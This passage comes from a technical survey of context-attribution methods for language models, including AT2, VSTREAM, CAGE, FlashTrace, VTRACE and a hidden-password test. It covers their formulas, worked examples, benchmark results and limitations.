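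The main objection to all removal methods, which also applied to the missing start marker, is that the output may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because information is missing. The problem is worst when deleting single words, since this often leaves an ungrammatical sentence. Deleting a whole sentence leaves the others grammatical but can change their meaning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie.

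C-LIME keeps its inputs close to the original by removing at most three units at a time, while ContextCite removes about half of the document. In a comparison on DistilBART, C-LIME clearly outperformed an ordinary version of LIME with the same units and the same number of runs. But small deletions can't reveal the effect of information that the document repeats many times. If five sentences state the answer, deleting any three leaves the answer in the document, so all five score zero.

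Another approach is to replace words instead of deleting them. ReAGent, a 2024 method by Zhao and Shan, replaces randomly chosen words with likely alternatives predicted by a second language model, RoBERTa. It updates the scores according to how much the prediction changes and repeats the process. Noiser, from 2025, keeps every token in place and adds limited random noise to the embeddings. This avoids gaps in the text, but the noisy embeddings generally don't correspond to any real token.

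Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, take replacement to its logical end. They keep the token's position and average over every token in the vocabulary that could stand there, weighted by how likely the model considers it given the rest of the prompt:

score = log [ p(answer | prompt) / Σₜ p(answer | prompt with t) × p(t | rest of prompt) ]

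Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 with the real token and 0.1 with any other. If the rest of the prompt gives the real token a probability of 0.25, the average is 0.3 and the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If the rest of the prompt gives it a probability of 0.99, the average is 0.892 and the score is 0.009. With natural replacements, a word can therefore appear not to matter when the surrounding text reveals it, because the model or the replacement procedure can restore it. An exact calculation must also consider every token in the vocabulary for each position.

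Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried filling the gaps with words from BERT and found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string. This suggests that the gaps may do less harm than the objection implies. But they tested the scores by deleting text, which can't show whether natural replacements would better explain how a model handles complete text.

How much the objection matters depends on what the user wants to know. It matters less to someone deciding which passages to cut from a document, because they want the effect of the cuts, including any effect of making the input unusual. Someone who wants to know which passages the model relied on in the full document has to assume that the model processes a half-empty document in the same way. Checking ContextCite's predictions on further deletions doesn't test this assumption, because those documents also have passages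 missing.

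## AT2: learning which attention heads predict the effect of removal

ContextCite needs a new set of removals for every document. AT2 (Attribution with Attention) does its removals during training instead. It learns from them which attention heads best predict the effects of removal, then scores the sources of any new answer from the attention weights alone. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* introduces the method and tests it on three models.

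### One coefficient for each head

Attention heads in the same model can attend to very different parts of the input. The researchers gave Phi-3.5-mini a report of an American football game and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. The model answered 21 yards and added that Rackers had made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. While it wrote that second sentence, head 4 in layer 19 attended strongly to those three distances in the report. Head 22 in layer 6 and head 10 in layer 25 attended to parts of the report that seem unrelated to field goals. Averaging the attention weights over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

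Wu and others had already found "retrieval heads", which copy information directly from the supplied text. Averaging attention across heads gives a retrieval head no more influence than a head that attends mostly to punctuation. If only a few of a model's thousand heads are useful for attribution, the others can easily dominate the average.

AT2 therefore gives each head h its own coefficient θₕ:

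scoreᵢ = Σₕ θₕ · aₕ(i)

Here aₕ(i) is the sum of head h's attention weights on the tokens of source i, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficients stay the same for every prompt, so AT2 needs only 1,024 of them for Llama 3.1 8B, one per head. If all the coefficients are equal, the method reduces to averaged attention.

An invented example shows what the coefficients can change. A document has a headline and a sentence that states the answer, and the model has two heads.

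| | Headline | Answer sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from head 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Attention from head 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Plain average | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Coefficients of 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

The plain average ranks the headline first because head 1 attends to it heavily. With coefficients of 0.1 for head 1 and 0.9 for head 2, the answer sentence ranks first by a wide margin.

### Training on random removals

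Training finds the coefficients in four steps:

1. The model answers a prompt from a training set, such as a question about a supplied text.
2. A program hides each token of the text with a probability of ½ and measures how likely one sentence of the original answer remains. It does this 32 times.
3. The program converts the probabilities to log-odds, as ContextCite does. It predicts each result by adding up the scores of the tokens that are still visible.
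4. An optimiser adjusts the coefficients to increase the correlation between the 32 predictions and the 32 measurements, averaged over many prompts.

Training AT2 took 2,000 prompts and about 64,000 runs of the model. ContextCite would need the same number of runs to explain 2,000 answers, so AT2 saves computation only when it is used to explain more than 2,000. The coefficients start equal, so training begins from averaged attention and improves on it.

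The last step uses Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the predictions and measurements lie on a rising straight line. In the example with two heads, suppose the log-odds of the answer are 2 when the answer sentence is visible and −1 when it is hidden, whether or not the headline is visible. Over the four ways of hiding or showing the two sources, the predictions from the plain average correlate at 0.61 with the true values. Coefficients of 0.1 and 0.9 raise this to 0.96.

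Coefficients of −0.125 and 1 would do even better, because head 1's attention to the headline would exactly cancel head 2's, giving the headline a score of 0 and raising the correlation to 1. But the heads will divide their attention differently in the next document, so the same coefficients may not cancel there. Training therefore has to produce coefficients that work across all 2,000 prompts, even if they aren't the best ones for each prompt.

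Training always used single tokens as sources, but the same coefficients also worked well for sentences. A sentence's AT2 score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so a user can switch between tokens and sentences without retraining.

### Results on three models

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini on four datasets of news summaries and questions about supplied texts. A third model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its sources included the sentences or tokens of that reasoning as well as any supplied text. The researchers used 400 examples from each dataset and measured two metrics that ContextCite also uses, the top-k drop for the five highest-scoring sources and the linear datamodeling score.

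AT2 consistently outperformed averaged attention and gradient scores on both measures. It did about as well as a ContextCite-style linear model fitted separately to each answer, even when that model used many more than 32 removals. Averaged attention did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the same contrast between earlier Llama and Phi models in their work on ContextCite.

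The learned coefficients may explain this difference. In Phi-3.5-mini, the large coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers, so an average over all layers includes many heads that are of little use for attribution. In Llama 3.1 8B, the large coefficients are spread more evenly across layers, so averaging may hurt attribution less. The researchers did not test this explanation.

Coefficients learned from Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions, worked about as well on other tasks as coefficients learned from examples of those tasks. The head with the highest coefficient after this training attended to words in the football report that were clearly relevant to the field goals.

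These tests somewhat favour AT2 over gradients and averaged attention, because AT2 is trained to maximise something very close to the linear datamodeling score. It is fairer to compare AT2 with the linear model fitted to each answer, which also learns from random removals. AT2 roughly matched that model, even though the model had the advantage of learning from removals from the very text in question.

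AT2 is also much faster once it has its coefficients. Many programs use FlashAttention, which computes attention efficiently without storing the weights, so AT2 has to recompute them from the model's saved internal vectors. Even with this recomputation, on HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 8B, AT2 took less than half as long as one forward pass and less than an eighth as long as one backward pass. The 32 forward passes that ContextCite needs would take more than 64 times as long as AT2 if run one after another.

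The researchers then used the scores to shorten prompts. A HotpotQA question comes with several passages, only two of which are needed for the answer. They kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and had the model answer again. Over 4,000 questions, this improved the answers of all the models they tested. It helped more than choosing passages by averaged attention or by a separate linear model with 32 removals. For this experiment, they trained AT2 on HotpotQA, which may have given it an advantage over the other two methods.

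### What the coefficients show about attention

Much of the 2019 dispute was about whether one set of attention weights can explain a prediction. AT2's results support the critics' case against raw weights, because a plain average over heads can be badly wrong. But they also show that attention weights contain a lot of information about the effects of removal, provided one knows which heads predict those effects.

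A high coefficient means that a head's attention helps predict the effect of removing a sentence, but the model may not rely on that head. For example, a head could attend to the right sentence while later layers erase all of the head's output, as in the adversarial four-layer model from the first section. Training would still give the head a high coefficient, because its attention would help predict what happens when that sentence is removed.

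A coefficient can also only preserve or reverse the order of the tokens within one head. In the three-token head, token A has an attention weight of 0.7 but contributes almost nothing. Multiplying all three weights by the same positive number keeps A first, and a negative number would put A last but B only second. AT2 can rank B first only if other heads attend to B more. The method works because real models have many heads. It would have few useful heads to choose from in a model like those of Pruthi and colleagues, who trained every head to keep its attention off certain words.

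*Learning to Attribute with Attention* names two further limits of attention as a predictor. The weights don't capture interactions between sources, such as two sentences that each give the answer on their own. They also reflect every likely continuation at that point. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the heads probably attend to words that support either. AT2 would then give identical scores for "cat" and "dog", because attention weights don't depend on the target. A gradient or a removal test could distinguish them.

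### Masked text and scores without units

During training, AT2 removes a token by masking it in every layer and head, so that no other token can attend to it. This has the same effect as deletion in a single head, but the two can differ in a full model because masking leaves the other tokens in their original positions, whereas deleting a sentence moves everything after it forward. Coefficients fitted to masked text may therefore predict the effect of editing a prompt less well than the effect of masking. The HotpotQA experiment is somewhat reassuring because the researchers left the low-scoring passages out of the new prompt altogether.

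The scores also have no fixed unit, because multiplying all the predictions by a positive number doesn't change their correlation with the measurements. In the example with two heads, coefficients of 1 and 9 would fit as well as 0.1 and 0.9. The answer sentence would then score 5.5 instead of 0.55, although hiding it lowers the log-odds by 3 either way.

Training computes the correlation separately for each prompt, so the missing factor can differ between prompts. A score of 0.5 may therefore mean a much larger effect for a sentence in one document than for a sentence in another. ContextCite's scores are estimated changes in log-odds, so they can show when an answer hardly depended on its document. AT2 would still rank the sentences in that case, and a heatmap scaled to the highest score would highlight the top sentence as strongly as it would for an answer that depended heavily on its document.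 A few real removals would be enough to estimate the factor for one answer.

Finally, the coefficients must be learned separately for each model. Head 4 in layer 19 of Phi-3.5-mini, for example, has no counterpart in Llama 3.1 8B. Cohen-Wang's *AT2*, the page for the method's software package, offers ready-made coefficients for several popular models, including Phi-4-mini.

### Image regions scored while a model reasons

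Scores that take a fraction of a forward pass to compute can be shown while the model is still writing. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies AT2's idea to models that reason about images. Its system, VSTREAM, divides an image into 16 to 128 regions, such as objects or blocks of text, and scores each region for every step of the model's reasoning. For example, when the model works out a chess move from a picture of the board, the user can see which squares each step drew on. A background process calculates the scores for one step while the model writes the next.

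Training closely follows AT2, with 32 random maskings of image regions for each example and one coefficient per head. Training on 2,000 examples took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. Kang and colleagues tested the result on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using mathematics, science, documents, code and general images. Each table cell gives the average linear datamodeling score, then the average top-k drop for five regions.

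| Model | Random scores | Averaged attention | AttnLRP | VSTREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.31, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.29 | 0.71, 0.89 | 0.72, 1.00 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 0.31, 0.12 | 0.41, 0.31 | 0.69, 0.84 | 0.70, 0.98 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 0.29, 0.14 | 0.40, 0.31 | 0.70, 0.91 | 0.70, 1.02 |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 0.30, 0.15 | 0.41, 0.35 | 0.71, 0.89 | 0.70, 1.00 |

Averaged attention had a correlation of 0.40 on the first measure, only slightly better than the 0.3 or so that random scores reach. Random scores probably do this well because they are all positive, so their sum rises with the number of visible regions, as does the probability of the original text. The top-k drop is easier to interpret, and on that measure the learned coefficients did about three times as well as averaged attention.

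VSTREAM matched AttnLRP on the first measure, beat it on the second, and was much faster. Scoring ten tokens with Qwen3-VL took 0.024 seconds, compared with 2.6 for AttnLRP and 0.020 for averaged attention. Some of the gain over averaged attention may not come from the coefficients, because VSTREAM averages the attention over a region's tokens, whereas the averaged-attention baseline adds it up, which favours large regions.

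Kang and colleagues also replaced the weighted sum with small neural networks. The weighted sum, with 1,152 coefficients, explained 65% of the variation in the measured effects, while a network with 295,424 parameters explained 67%. A more flexible formula therefore predicts the effects only slightly better from the same attention weights. Explaining the remaining variation would probably require other information, such as the value vectors.

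The choice of training examples mattered more than it did for AT2. Coefficients trained only on mathematics had a linear datamodeling score of 0.72 on mathematics but 0.54 on documents. Training on a mixture of all five types mostly fixed this. Without retraining, the system scored 0.67 on medical scans, compared with 0.41 for averaged attention.

VSTREAM learns only from examples that the model answered correctly, and it is less accurate when the model answers incorrectly. In reasoning that led to a wrong answer, its predictions started to match the measured effects less closely about a fifth of the way through. Kang and colleagues suggest that this drop may be an early warning of failure. But detecting it requires measuring the real effects of masking, which takes the heavy computation that VSTREAM is meant to avoid. The more immediate problem for users who want to find out why an answer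 is wrong is that the heatmap is least reliable in those cases.

It may also be possible to predict failed reasoning from the predicted scores alone. When reasoning failed, the important regions changed more erratically from step to step. Kang and colleagues used this pattern to predict failure 30% of the way through, but their AUC of 0.69 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) is too low to rely on for a single answer.

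### From influence to evidence

Other systems use learned attention weights for corroborative attribution, which means finding text that supports an answer. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) adapts AT2 to language models that choose from a fixed list of answers without writing any text. The method learns from the effects of removing one sentence or table row at a time. It gives each head two coefficients, one for attention from the last position of the prompt and one for average attention from the positions just before it. It adds 2 to 7% to the time the model takes to decide.

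Cheng and colleagues compared the scores with passages that people had marked as evidence for 3,279 questions. Jevidence did better than AT2, mainly because of the attention from the earlier positions. More surprisingly, it also did better than leave-one-out, which supplied its training targets. Its top-ranked passage matched the marked evidence more often on 20 of 24 models.

No method can beat leave-one-out at predicting the effect of removing a single passage, so Jevidence must reflect something else. The likely explanation is that the errors and oddities in the removal effects differ from question to question and largely cancel out in training, while some heads' tendency to attend to relevant text remains.

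A further experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers asked models whether a proposed answer to a financial question was correct, and the proposal was either the right number, a wrong number or the letter x. Leave-one-out became much worse at finding the marked evidence when the proposal was wrong or meaningless, but Jevidence's performance hardly changed. Jevidence also often found the right evidence when the model's decision was wrong. This is useful in a tool for finding evidence, but it would be a reason to doubt Jevidence as an explanation of the model's decision, because the passage it highlights may not be the one that misled the model.

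*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) compared three ways of weighting heads when choosing documents to cite: equal weights, AT2's coefficients, and an average over only the 16 or 32 heads that had given relevant documents the most attention in training. Across six Llama and Qwen models, both trained methods beat equal weights in almost every test. Much of the benefit may therefore come from leaving out unhelpful heads. *Reading Citations from Attention* takes its citations from a single retrieval head, chosen in advance for how well its attention links statements to the sentences that support them.

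All three attention methods in Buchmann and Gurevych's study were better at finding a document that contains the words of the answer than one needed for an earlier reasoning step. Suppose someone asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that the capital is Kinshasa, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. The answer is just the date, so the attention methods tend to find the second document and miss the first.

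Attention also pointed to the right documents less reliably when the Qwen models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the citations improved after Buchmann and Gurevych masked the reasoning. A likely cause is that the reasoning already contains the date, so the model can copy it from there instead of from the document.

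## CAGE: tracing an answer back through the model's own reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers bases the answer mostly on text it has just written. AT2 can score that text along with the prompt, but its scores don't show which parts of the prompt the reasoning came from.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, illustrate the problem with one retrieval question for Qwen3 8B. The reasoning tokens received about 80% of the total attribution score, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer. The researchers also ranked the prompt tokens alone. The top tenth contained 26% of the tokens needed for the answer when the model answered directly, but less than 10% when it reasoned first, which is no better than a random ranking. This is only one example, but it shows that direct scores on the prompt can mislead even a user who knows that low scores don't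 prove the prompt didn't matter.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes a remedy called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). CAGE scores how much each earlier token influenced each generated token, then traces that influence back to the prompt.

### Multiplying influence along paths

CAGE can use almost any attribution method as its base method. The base method explains each generated token in turn, and its scores fill one row of a table T, with a column for every token in the text. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its total:

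Aᵢⱼ = max(Tᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(Tᵢₖ, 0)

In the resulting table A, influence runs only from earlier tokens to later generated ones, and each generated token's incoming scores are non-negative and add up to 1.

Suppose the prompt contains the words P and Q, and the model generates two tokens. The first draws 0.9 of its score from P and 0.1 from Q. The second draws 0.8 from the first generated token and 0.2 from Q.

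| | P | Q | First generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generated token | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Second generated token, direct | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second generated token, propagated | 0.72 | 0.28 | – |

Most earlier methods keep only the direct scores on the prompt, so they would give Q all the credit for the second token. CAGE also counts the paths through the first token. P gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and Q gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

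For any generated token t and prompt token p, the rule is

total(t, p) = A(t, p) + Σ_g A(t, g) × total(g, p)

where g runs over the tokens generated before t. In matrix form, with rows of zeros added for the prompt tokens, all the totals come from one calculation:

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

A² contains the paths with two steps, A³ those with three, and so on. The sum is finite because every step goes back to an earlier token. For each generated token, the totals over the prompt add up to 1 because every path ends in the prompt. To explain an answer of several tokens, CAGE adds up the rows for those tokens.

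The order of calculation matters when working token by token. Suppose a third token draws only on the second. It should inherit the second token's propagated scores of 0.72 and 0.28. Walker and Ewetz's step-by-step formula gives this result only if the second token's row already contains those propagated scores. If the row contained the direct scores instead, P would get a score of zero.

### From a token table to a sentence table

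Walker and Ewetz split the prompt and the response into sentences in their experiments, which makes the graph smaller and easier to read. For each pair of sentences, they average all the scores between the tokens of one and the tokens of the other. Removal methods can skip this averaging by removing whole sentences.

Sequence Salience adds scores up, which gives long segments an advantage. Averaging avoids this but can hide a single decisive word. Suppose one token in a 10-token generated sentence depends on one prompt token with a score of 10, and all other scores are zero. If the prompt token is in a five-token sentence, the average is 10/50, or 0.2. In a 20-token sentence, it is 10/200, or 0.05.

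Treating each sentence as one unit can also merge paths that should stay separate. Suppose the prompt has one sentence about Anna's apples and one about Ben's. The model draws equally on both to write "Anna has 3 apples and Ben has 5", then draws only on that sentence to write "Ben eats 2 of his 5." A sentence table gives half the credit for the model's second sentence to the prompt's sentence about Anna, although it is irrelevant to what Ben has left. A token table could trace the "5" back to the prompt's sentence about Ben alone.

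### The gain over direct scores

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five base methods on two Llama 3 models (3B and 8B) and two Qwen 3 models (4B and 8B). They used three datasets:

- Facts gives the model nine claims from Wikipedia and pairs them with a response that lists three. The task is to explain two of the three.
- Math contains arithmetic word problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences.
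- MorehopQA asks questions that require combining several facts, such as how many letters lie between the first and last letters of a film director's first name.

For the deletion tests, the researchers replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and tracked the probability of the original output. The RISE score is the area under the resulting probability curve, so lower is better. A related score, MAS, adds a penalty when the sizes of the attribution scores don't match the changes in probability.

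On Math, they also measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences that get 0.5 to 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. Higher is better. The table shows results for Qwen 3 8B, with the direct score first and CAGE's second.

| Base method | MorehopQA, RISE | Math, RISE | Math, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395, 0.361 | 0.204, 0.196 | 0.582, 0.580 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.383, 0.369 | 0.223, 0.218 | 0.406, 0.399 |
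| Removal, change in all probabilities | 0.249, 0.236 | 0.161, 0.158 | 0.423, 0.446 |
| ReAGent | 0.307, 0.233 | 0.202, 0.149 | 0.250, 0.436 |
| Removal, drop in log-probability | 0.305, 0.230 | 0.195, 0.154 | 0.230, 0.425 |

CAGE did better in all 120 deletion comparisons across the four models. The average improvement was 11% on MorehopQA and Facts and 16% on Math. This consistency is impressive, although the comparisons overlap because RISE and MAS use the same deletions. Some scores barely improved, such as one on Facts that fell from 0.185 to 0.184.

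The choice of base method often mattered more than the propagation. On MorehopQA, all three removal and replacement methods did better without CAGE than Integrated Gradients did with it.

The paper's headline figure, an average gain of up to 40%, comes from the coverage measure, on which CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons. This is weaker evidence because even scores can raise coverage. Suppose a problem has three relevant and three unrelated sentences. A relevant sentence counts as covered if it gets between 1/6 and 1/2 of the credit, so a method that gave all six sentences the same score would get perfect coverage without distinguishing the relevant sentences from the unrelated ones. Propagation averages many rows, which probably makes scores more even and could explain part of the gain.

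### Errors, signs and shares

Multiplying scores along a path also compounds their errors, so a bias toward the start marker grows with every step, as it does in attention rollout. Suppose the first generated token depends only on P, and each later token depends only on the one before it. P should then get all the credit for every generated token. But if the base method wrongly gives the start marker half of each token's credit, P gets 0.5 for the first generated token and 0.03 for the fifth, with the other 0.97 going to the start marker.

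Setting negative scores to zero removes all opposing influence, including some that indirectly supports the answer. If P makes a reasoning step less likely, and that step makes the answer less likely, P supports the answer through that step, but CAGE drops both links. Walker and Ewetz accept this loss because keeping negative scores made the propagated scores switch sign repeatedly and sometimes grow out of control.

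The CAGE paper concludes that both conditions on the table are necessary, but its own test supports this less clearly. On MorehopQA with Qwen 3 8B, leaving out the division by row totals worsened RISE for sentence removal from 0.186 to 0.212. For attention × Integrated Gradients, the same change improved RISE from 0.351 to 0.346, a difference too small to matter with 100 examples.

The division also discards information about how strongly the prompt influenced the answer. If a model learned an answer in training and hardly uses the prompt, the prompt's scores still add up to 1.

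*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs by avoiding paths between tokens. It explains the log-probability of the entire response, including the reasoning, so a prompt word gets credit for any reasoning token it made more likely. The method runs the model once on the original prompt and once with the explained tokens masked, keeping the response fixed. It then works backward through the model using the average slope between the two runs. The score is this slope times the change in the input, which for min(x, 1) gives the same result as Integrated Gradients. The signed scores add up to the measured change in log-probability.

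On Qwen3 8B, DeltaTrace had the best RISE score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. On a set of competition math problems it scored 0.232, compared with 0.349 for the next best method. But when the target is the whole response, a prompt word that affected only a side remark in the reasoning also gets credit. CAGE would give that word little credit if the answer didn't draw on the remark.

### Thousands of reasoning tokens

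CAGE needs a row of scores for every generated token, so the computation required rises quickly with the length of the reasoning. According to Pan and colleagues, explaining a 5,000-token response with Integrated Gradients can take over 10 hours.

Their own method, FlashTrace, builds on Information Flow Routes and scores a whole span of tokens at once. In each attention head, a token's value vector is the same whichever later token attends to it, so FlashTrace can add up the attention weights from all the tokens in the span and multiply by the value vector once. It scores the answer in one pass and the reasoning in a second, weighting each reasoning token by its score from the first. In the example with P and Q, the second pass divides the first generated token's 0.8 into 0.72 for P and 0.08 for Q, which gives the same totals as CAGE. By default FlashTrace stops there, so it misses influence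 that passes through two or more reasoning tokens in turn.

For a response of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds, while Information Flow Routes took over 38 minutes. The evidence that the second pass helps is much weaker. On MorehopQA, RISE was 0.127 without it, 0.128 with it and 0.133 with two more passes. These numbers show almost no difference, although Pan and colleagues describe the second pass as a significant improvement. This may be because the reasoning can receive most of the attribution without changing the ranking of the prompt tokens, and RISE depends only on that ranking.

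Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reduce the computation needed by dividing the text into larger units and removing one at a time. A single run shows how removing a unit affects every later unit, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of units. In tests on four reasoning models, their scores were consistently more faithful than those of other methods. But like leave-one-out, the method can miss information that the reasoning repeats, and repetition is common. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* reports that most of a long reasoning trace is repetitive or cut-off text that contributes little to the answer.

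The text between a source and an answer can also include tool results and earlier replies. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces statements back through the turns of a conversation. In one example, an airline's AI agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. Direct attribution points to a message that confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. Tracing further back leads to the customer's health reason for cancelling.

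Across four models, tracing raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. Other language models supplied most of the reference answers by judging where each piece of information originated. The test therefore measures whether the method finds the right origin, which may differ from what influenced the model. In one of the two datasets, GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations but the attribution scores came from open models, so the scores can't show what GPT-4.1 relied on.

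### VTRACE: images and text together

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, extend the idea to models that reason about images. Their method, VTRACE, also adds up all paths in one calculation:

R = γW + γ²W² + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

W holds the direct scores between tokens, and γ controls the weight of longer paths. The direct scores resemble value-weighted attention, but VTRACE first subtracts the average value vector for the token's type (image or text) from each token's value vector, so that a token gets credit only for what distinguishes it from other tokens of the same type. VTRACE then divides the whole table by its largest entry, rather than making each row add up to 1 as CAGE does.

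In one example, the important part of the picture was an officer's cap, which affected the answer through reasoning words such as "wearing" and "badge". Among 176 image patches, the cap ranked 164th by direct score, 51st by the strongest path alone, and second by the sum of all paths.

Text tokens also tend to outrank image tokens, so VTRACE rescales the image scores. It measures how much the log-probability of the response falls when it masks the image, the text or both, then uses Shapley values to divide the joint effect between the image and the text. If the falls are 2, 4 and 8 respectively, the image gets (2 + 8 − 4)/2 = 3 and the text gets (4 + 8 − 2)/2 = 5, so the image tokens together receive three eighths of the credit.

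Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE on six sets of visual reasoning questions, mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B. When they ranked image and text tokens together, VTRACE improved the average RISE score by 18% over earlier methods. Adding up paths mattered far more here than the second pass did in FlashTrace. Removing the path sums worsened RISE from 0.187 to 0.273, while removing the rescaling raised it only to 0.200. VTRACE did about equally well on correct and incorrect answers, with RISE scores of 0.171 and 0.176, which would make it useful for investigating mistakes, where VSTREAM was less reliable.

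### If the model wrote its reasoning again

All these methods explain a response that already exists. Suppose a prompt mentions 3 boxes of 4 apples, and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and answers 12. If a user changes the 3 in the prompt to a 5 but keeps the original reasoning, the model will probably still answer 12, because that follows from the reasoning. If the model writes its reasoning again, it should answer 20. CAGE can correctly trace the 12 back to the 3, but it can't predict the new answer.

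Removing an input with a high path score may not change the answer. If the user deletes a hint that led to the original reasoning, the model may still reach the same answer through different reasoning. Conversely, a word with a low score may determine which of two opening sentences the model writes, and so change the reasoning that follows.

The deletion tests can't settle this either, because they measure the probability of the original text without letting the model write a new one. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that interpreting a model's reasoning requires resampling it, or having the model write it again. To see the effect of changing the prompt, a user would have to compare many responses from before and after the change, as in distribution-based sensitivity analysis. Path scores could help the user choose which parts to change first.

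## Two tests of attribution scores: a hidden password and controlled deletion

Researchers usually can't check attribution scores against a right answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, tried to build prompts that allow this check. They hid a password in a long irrelevant text, had a model repeat the password, and measured what share of the total score fell on the text needed to answer.

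### The password to the zone of Hagazin

Each prompt begins with instructions to answer briefly and only from the document that follows. The document is a long passage about unrelated things, such as taking earplugs to an island off the coast of Maine. One sentence in it gives the password to the zone of Hagazin as "Yin", and the prompt ends by asking for that password. The names are invented, so the model can't have learned the answer in training.

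After checking that the model answered correctly, the researchers scored every prompt token for its influence on "Yin" and rescaled the scores to add up to 1. Their measure is

hit ratio = (score on the instructions, password sentence and question) / (total score)

They averaged it over prompts with the password sentence at different depths, from 10% to 90% of the way through the text.

| Hit ratio | Llama 2 7B, 1,000 tokens | Llama 2 7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 1,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 10,000 tokens |
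|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5% | 1.9% | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Gradient times input | 12.2% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 5.2% | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| ATMAN | 19.9% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 3.1% |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 41.8% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 15.4% |

The first row gives every token the same score. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values by running the model on samples of the tokens, and ATMAN changes the attention to a token and measures the effect on the output. AT2 uses attention weights, with a learned coefficient for each head. Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) is the researchers' own method.

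At 10,000 tokens, every method except ABO put more than 94% of its score on irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods fail on long prompts and could mislead users. In an example with AT2, much of the misplaced score fell on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

### How much of the collapse is dilution

The hit ratio falls as a prompt gets longer, even if the method works equally well at every length. The Llama prompts have about 75 relevant tokens whatever their length, so if every token had the same score, the relevant tokens would get 7.5% of the total at 1,000 tokens and 1.9% at 4,000. Suppose instead that a method gives each relevant token a score of 10 and each irrelevant one a score of 1. It ranks every relevant token above every irrelevant one at any length, but its hit ratio falls from 45% at 1,000 tokens to 7% at 10,000.

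Dividing each hit ratio by the hit ratio that equal scores would give removes most of this effect. The resulting quotient compares the average score of a relevant token with the average over the whole prompt. For AT2 on Mistral, this quotient rose from 2.8 at 1,000 tokens to 7.8 at 10,000. On Llama, it rose from 2.8 to 4.9 at 3,000 tokens, then fell to 3.5 at 4,000. By this measure, AT2 distinguished relevant from irrelevant text better in the longest prompts than in the shortest.

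The gradient methods still look poor after the correction. With gradient norm, a relevant token scored between 1.2 and 2.2 times the average. Gradient times input did worse than giving every token the same score at 4,000 tokens on Llama.

The test also assumes that the irrelevant text has no influence on the answer, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Every token receives a share of each head's attention, so removing the passage about earplugs would probably change the probability of "Yin" a little. An accurate method would therefore give some of these tokens small scores, which can add up to most of the total across 9,900 tokens.

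A bad method can also get a high hit ratio. One that gave its entire score to the first word of the instructions would get 100%, although that word contains nothing about the password. Attention rollout comes close to this in a deep left-to-right model. A better test would check whether "Yin" in the password sentence ranks among the top few tokens, because neither the length of the passage nor a high score on the instructions would help a method pass.

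Pramanik and colleagues built a similar test by joining an item from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, to one from SciQ, a set of science questions. Their test also compares shares of the total score, so the length of the irrelevant passage affects it in the same way.

### Attention Bias Optimization

ABO came from an experiment that put three contradictory passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin", in one prompt. The model tended to answer with whichever came first. The researchers then added an increasing bias to the attention logits of the second password sentence, which made every head attend to it more. The probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer changed from "Yin" to "Vin".

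ABO searches for the biases that most favour a chosen output:

1. It gives each input token j one bias αⱼ, which it adds to that token's attention logit in every head and layer.
2. It runs the model with these biases and computes the probability of the target token.
3. It adjusts the biases to reduce the loss below, and repeats this for 50 to 200 steps.
4. It uses the final biases as the attribution scores.

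loss = −log p(target) + λ Σⱼ σ(αⱼ)

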